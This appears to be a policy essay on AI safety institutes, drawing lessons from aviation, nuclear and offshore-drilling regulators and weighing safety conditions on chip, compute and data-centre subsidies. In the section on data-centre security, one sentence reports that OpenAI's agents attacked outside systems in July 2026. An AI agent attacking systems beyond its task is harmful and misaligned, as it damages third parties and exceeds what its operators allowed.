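Britain made a similar choice on 14 February 2025, when technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images.

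The change therefore reduced attention to social harms more than to catastrophic ones. In July 2025 the Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which suggests it had not given up on safety. People who worry about unfair decisions in welfare or policing have more reason to complain, because the Institute had studied AI's effects on society from the start.

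On the day of the name change, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. This made Kyle's department a partner of a company whose models the department's Institute tests. The Institute has since found several weaknesses in Anthropic's models, so the agreement has not obviously made it reluctant to criticise the company. That risk will grow if public services come to depend on one developer, because a bad test result would then embarrass the department as well as the company.

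### Regulators that once promoted what they policed

Clayton defends doing both jobs at once by pointing to aviation. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him telling CNBC, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did have both tasks for decades, but Congress later decided that giving it both was a mistake.

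In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an internal FAA report had recommended considering whether to recertify the airline. That year Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority, although the law still directs it to encourage the industry's development.

The new wording did not make the FAA independent of the companies it supervised. Boeing employees carried out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had come to depend on Boeing for expertise as well as labour. AI testers also depend on developers for expertise, since developers know their own models best.

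Aviation's separation of accident investigation was more successful. A 1974 law made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The board cannot ground an aircraft, but it publishes its findings, and the department must respond formally to its recommendations. Its members have fixed terms, though Trump dismissed one early in 2025. A testing institute without regulatory powers could work much the same way.

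Nuclear power offers the clearest example of a conflict over publication. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and licensed them. In 1964–65 its researchers updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that one could kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in the original. The commission also held military secrets, but it withheld this update until 1973 in large part because it worried about public opinion.

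In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and promotion eventually went to the Department of Energy. The regulator now had a single task, but after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced it. Critics later complained that a body responsible only for safety has little reason to care about the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the regulator not to limit those benefits unnecessarily.

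The Minerals Management Service had an even more direct financial conflict. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and policed the safety of their rigs. Investigators had found some of its employees taking gifts from oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers. The government then divided leasing, safety and revenue among three bodies. In 2016 congressional auditors still found weaknesses in the new safety bureau's investigations and enforcement. The separation was also incomplete, because the leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary.

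These cases support separation, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented, because technology, training and company practices changed at the same time. Separation at least gave someone responsibility for safety without a duty to expand the industry.

The comparison with AI is weakest on legal powers. The FAA, the nuclear commission and the drilling agency could each refuse permission, so removing their promotional duties changed how they used a power they already had. The American and British AI institutes have no such power, so independence would protect their reports but would not let them block a model's release.

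The older agencies also had larger staffs and their own legal authority. If Congress moved the small American testing centre out of its department without giving it more money or a right of access, the centre might become easier to ignore. It also relies on NIST for measurement experts and credibility, which it could lose in a move.

Moving the centre to another department could create new conflicts of interest. Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would require a study of moving it out of NIST, and some members of Congress have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. According to Transformer, one reason is that the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth. But the Department of Energy, which inherited the promotion of nuclear power, now helps to run the Genesis Mission, and the Department of War wants AI for military use. Moving the centre to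 either department might improve its access to computers or classified information without separating it from the promotion of AI.

Some protections don't require a new agency. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within a set period, with a security exception that a congressional committee could review. British ministers could adopt a similar publication rule without legislation, though a later government could drop it just as easily.

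## Can subsidies carry safety conditions?

A testing institute that has no legal right to see a model could get access by contract. The government can ask to test a developer's model in return for public money or computing time. Chip and compute programmes already commonly attach conditions to their support, but so far these have mostly concerned jobs, local investment and national security.

### Conditions that already exist

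The CHIPS Act requires applicants to make commitments to workers and local communities. GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) lists the six criteria the Commerce Department used to choose the first projects: effect on economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce development, and broader impacts such as investment in local housing. Companies could strengthen the workforce part of an application by offering childcare or parental leave.

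Recipients also may not substantially expand chip production in China for ten years, with some exceptions for older kinds of chip, and Commerce can reclaim the award if they break this rule. The rule is a useful precedent for safety conditions because it covers a company's conduct outside the subsidized factory.

Since 2025, some awards have also involved government shareholdings, as with Intel. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) found that when Commerce set awards for new applicants, it considered the equity they offered. None of these terms concerns what an AI model can do.

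The EU's gigafactory tender comes closer to setting safety conditions. EuroHPC JU requires each project to comply with the AI Act and to screen everyone who uses the machines, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site. A public governance body must approve access for non-EU organisations that might raise security concerns. But the screening doesn't assess how dangerous users' models might be, and the AI Act already applies to developers that sell models in Europe.

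Bidders can earn up to 15 of 100 technical points for quality of service, which includes cybersecurity and "trustworthiness". The technical score is 40% of the quality assessment, so the category is worth 6% of the assessment. No criterion in the assessment rewards bidders for having users' models tested for dangerous capabilities. However, 40% to 50% of the computing time governments initially buy will come as ready-to-use AI services, which include safety guardrails and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act.

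Britain's Data Centre Covenant, published with the October 2026 Budget, offers faster grid connections instead of money. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists five tests for a "strategic" data centre: it must pay its fair share of energy costs, invest in the local community, meet high environmental standards, create jobs and use British suppliers, and strengthen national security. The security test includes cyber standards above the usual baseline and sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre. None of the tests concerns the safety of the models that run in the data centre, although better cyber security would make them harder to steal.

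### The chipmaker does not control the model

The largest subsidies go to chipmakers, but the dangers that safety institutes test for arise when a developer trains and releases a model. TSMC, for example, makes chips to other companies' designs. The designer sells them to server makers or cloud companies, and a developer may then rent them by the hour from another continent. By that point TSMC has no say in how they are used, so it could not comply with a clause in its grant agreement that demanded safe AI.

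A safety condition on a chip subsidy can reach AI developers if the chip's designer builds in a feature that works wherever the chip ends up. A condition on a data centre subsidy can also reach them, because the operator knows its customers and can measure how much computing each one does. Public compute is the most direct route, since the state decides which developers can use it and on what terms.

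### Model tests in return for public compute

Under this option, anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model on a public machine would have to let a safety institute test it before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so the contract for using the machine would give it a right of access it currently lacks.

One possible threshold for safety conditions is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Nvidia's 2022 flagship chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run would take about 7 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, or 12 days on 25,000 chips. The average request to Sovereign AI from British start-ups was for 335,000 chip-hours, about 5% of that amount, so the conditions would not apply to most small users.

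The tests would be cheap compared with the training. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 7 million chip-hours of training would cost $14 million. Ten testers at £150,000 a year each would cost £125,000 (about $160,000) for a month's work, just over 1% of the training cost. For a start-up whose rivals are about to release similar models, the delay could matter more than the expense.

The operator's usage records would show who had crossed the threshold, and the institute could compare digital fingerprints to check that the released model is the one it tested. A developer could evade the rule by finishing training on a private machine, or by adapting a powerful model that someone else has published, which takes far less computing. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover any model built even partly on the public machine.

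Even a well-written contract for public compute wouldn't cover the models that most worry the institutes, because the leading developers have their own data centres and would have no need to sign one.

### A reserved share of compute for safety research

A state that buys computing time can set some of it aside for safety researchers, as Britain does for its institute. American chip subsidies also offer a precedent, since some successful CHIPS Act applicants promised the Department of Defense priority access to critical technologies, according to GAO.

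In the first phase of the EU's gigafactories, governments plan to buy computing time for about €2 billion over five years. If they reserved 5% of that time for safety researchers, it would be worth €20 million a year, about twice the rough estimate of what the AI Office spends on regulatory staff and testing contracts. Commercial customers would lose nothing, but other public users would have 5% less time.

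Operators could publish the hours each project used, so outsiders could check whether researchers got their share. The most likely evasion is to label other work as safety research. An applicant might do this with a project to make a medical chatbot more accurate, and an official with a quota to fill would have little reason to object. An outside panel could judge the applications. Operators could also evade the condition by offering the reserved hours only when nobody else wants the machine, so the rules would need to guarantee large blocks of time.

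EuroHPC JU already expects gigafactory operators to make their best efforts to provide blocks of computing capacity when public authorities need them for very large jobs, such as training a foundation model. Safety researchers could use the same arrangement.

### Security standards for subsidised data centres

A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Governments could refuse support to a data centre unless it controls physical access, vets its staff, encrypts stored models and limits how much data can leave the building. Limiting outgoing data would also make it harder for AI agents to attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

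The cost of securing a site depends on how strong an attacker it must resist. For a site with 100,000 chips at $34,000 each, adding 1% to the chip bill costs $34 million. Retrofitting protections would probably cost more than building them in, so the original agreement should include this condition.

Inspectors can check a site by reading its records and hiring specialists to try to break in. The break-in attempt is the better test, because staff can be careless even when the records are perfect. Even if the subsidised site is secure, its customers might store copies of their models elsewhere. The EU tender leaves some room for this, because it lets large customers run their own part of a site and exempts them from some of the tender's rules on control and data storage.

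A cyber security requirement is the easiest condition to add, because the EU and Britain already ask for strong cyber security. It does nothing about a model that is dangerous even when its lawful owner controls it.

### Chips that report their location

A server at a known location can verify roughly where a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a coded message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 kilometres away, since that time covers the trip in both directions. Rerouting the message slows the reply, which can make the chip seem farther away but never closer.

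The feature would probably add little to the price of a $34,000 chip. Lost sales could cost more, because foreign buyers may suspect that a chip that reports to an American server could also spy on them or switch itself off. A smuggler could evade the check by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the server. Owners could also disconnect a chip, so regulators would need to treat a long gap in its reports as a warning.

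A grant to a chip factory is a poor way to get chips that report their location. Nvidia decides what goes into its chips, and if a subsidised factory in Arizona could make only chips with this feature, Nvidia could order chips without it from Taiwan. Conditions on an export licence or a large public purchase would put pressure on Nvidia directly.

Location reports also don't show who is using a chip. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in other countries until the United States moved to stop this in November 2026, and those chips could all have reported their locations accurately. This option mainly supports export controls and affects model safety only indirectly.

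### A fixed share of each programme for safety work

A legislature can avoid the problem of reaching developers by giving a percentage of each acceleration programme's budget to a testing institute or safety researchers. One percent of the $39 billion for American chip factories would be $390 million, or $78 million a year over five years, nearly eight times what the American testing centre received in 2026. Congress did something similar when it reserved $3.5 billion of the same money, about 9%, for secure military chips.

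If a law directed 1% of chip subsidies to the AI safety institute, chipmakers would receive 1% less, which would hardly change their plans. Auditors could trace the money through the budget. But a government could cancel out the gain by cutting the institute's ordinary budget by the same amount, so the law would also need to set a minimum for that budget. Officials could still relabel existing work as safety work.

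The share would also end with the programme. The CHIPS Act's last appropriation for factories was for 2026, while models will need testing for as long as companies release new ones. A fixed share is therefore a good way to pay for laboratories and computers, but not permanent staff.

### How much would a company accept?

A company will turn down a subsidy if the conditions cost more than the money is worth. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to invest in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a condition added 5% to the cost of the whole investment, it would cost Samsung $1.85 billion, and the company would still come out almost $2.9 billion ahead by accepting.

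For TSMC and Micron, the awards cover less than 4% of planned investment. If the same 5% condition applied to everything they plan to build, they would be better off refusing the money. The government could avoid this by applying the condition only to the factories in the original agreements, where the awards cover a larger share of the cost.

Most of the safety conditions described here would cost much less than 5%. A $50 million security upgrade would cost about 1% of Samsung's award. A rule about customers could cost far more. If Samsung had to refuse chip orders from developers that did not test their models, and this reduced its profit by $1 billion a year, the losses would exceed the award in less than five years.

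These sums assume that Samsung would build the factories without the award. If Samsung needs most of the money to make the project worthwhile, the government can demand much less. For example, if Samsung needs $4 billion of the $4.7 billion, it would cancel the project rather than accept conditions costing more than $700 million, or 1.9% of its investment. Commerce tried to set each award just high enough for the company to invest. If it succeeded, it left almost no room for further demands. A government can therefore impose the most expensive conditions on companies that would have built anyway, and subsidies to those companies achieve the least.

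A company that has already made other concessions for a subsidy has less reason to accept a safety condition as well. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. His department has since used its bargaining power to seek more investment from companies and, in some cases, shares in them.

Samsung could also refuse the award and keep the tax credit, which could be worth two to three times as much. Congress would have much more influence if it attached safety conditions to the credit, though tax officials are badly placed to judge AI safety.

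The British Covenant may give the government more bargaining power than a grant would. Legal 500 reports that Microsoft pulled out of a deal over a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex after the network operator reportedly warned that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, a one-year wait for electricity cost the operator up to $680 million. Such an operator should be willing to accept $50 million of security work to get connected a year sooner. BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) notes that the government plans to keep the Covenant's tests under review, so ministers can also add to them. They could require operators to report very large training runs to the AI Security Institute.

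The EU's payments are only partly a subsidy, because operators must provide computing time in return, at a discount. The EU will pay for time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. EuroHPC JU will sign separate contracts for the second phase, when the EU's payments could be up to four times as large. If the framework contract allows it, those contracts would be a good opportunity to add a model-testing condition for publicly bought time, because operators will have built their sites by then and will want the larger payments.

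### Do added conditions slow projects down?

The main objection is that a subsidy with too many purposes achieves none of them well. Each condition gives companies another form to fill in and officials another promise to check. If a chip programme also has to improve childcare, help poor regions and make AI safe, it may produce fewer chips and take longer to produce them.

CHIPS Act awards were slow. President Biden signed the act in August 2022, Commerce invited applications in February 2023, and no company received a final award until September 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, one applicant complained that year that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". While Samsung waited for its award, it delayed full production at its new Texas factory from 2024 to 2025, and some trade publications linked the delay to the wait.

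The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could speed up awards by reducing the number of criteria, but adds that this could also mean more risk, less accountability and less progress on Congress's other aims for the money. It does not link any delay to a particular condition. Officials also had to set up a new office and check whether each project was financially sound, which would have taken time even if the only aim had been to make chips. The other causes of delay it describes are shortages of skilled workers, weak customer demand and environmental review.

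There is little evidence that the extra criteria diluted the programme's main aim. GAO found that officials gave the most weight to economic and national security when they chose projects. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 project milestones, all by the dates in their contracts.

Some conditions can prevent delays. A commitment to training, such as the one TSMC reportedly made to the Arizona unions, can ease the shortage of skilled installers that held up its first factory there. DC Byte (2026), which sells data on data centres, expects the British Covenant's tests to raise building costs but thinks they could prevent delays and cancellations by winning over local residents. DC Byte has an interest in the industry's growth, but it has little reason to exaggerate the costs.

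A different problem with undemanding conditions is that companies may already meet them. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* quotes Walter Kulvik, a lawyer who works on digital infrastructure, as saying that the Covenant may not make much difference to the big developers because they already invest in local communities. Likewise, if a government only asks frontier developers for safety tests that they already allow voluntarily, they will agree at once and change nothing. The condition could still be worth having, because a developer that later withdrew its cooperation would be breaking a contract.

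The objection is strongest against conditions that officials must assess before construction can start. A rule about testing models trained on a public computer would not delay construction, since it applies only after the machine is running. Reserved computing time and a fixed share of the budget would not delay it either. Security standards add work at the design stage, but an operator can plan for them if they are in the first call for bids. Adding them after a company has ordered its equipment would be much more disruptive.

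Governments can drop conditions as easily as they add them, which may be a greater weakness. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce negotiated changes to 14 companies' awards. GAO reports that some of the changes removed requirements to provide childcare, although the law still requires commitments to workers. Commerce also removed milestones from Intel's agreement, and Intel no longer has to report progress on them. A contract amendment, which legislators don't vote on, could also remove a promise to let an institute test a model, unless the law itself required the test and set a penalty for refusing it.
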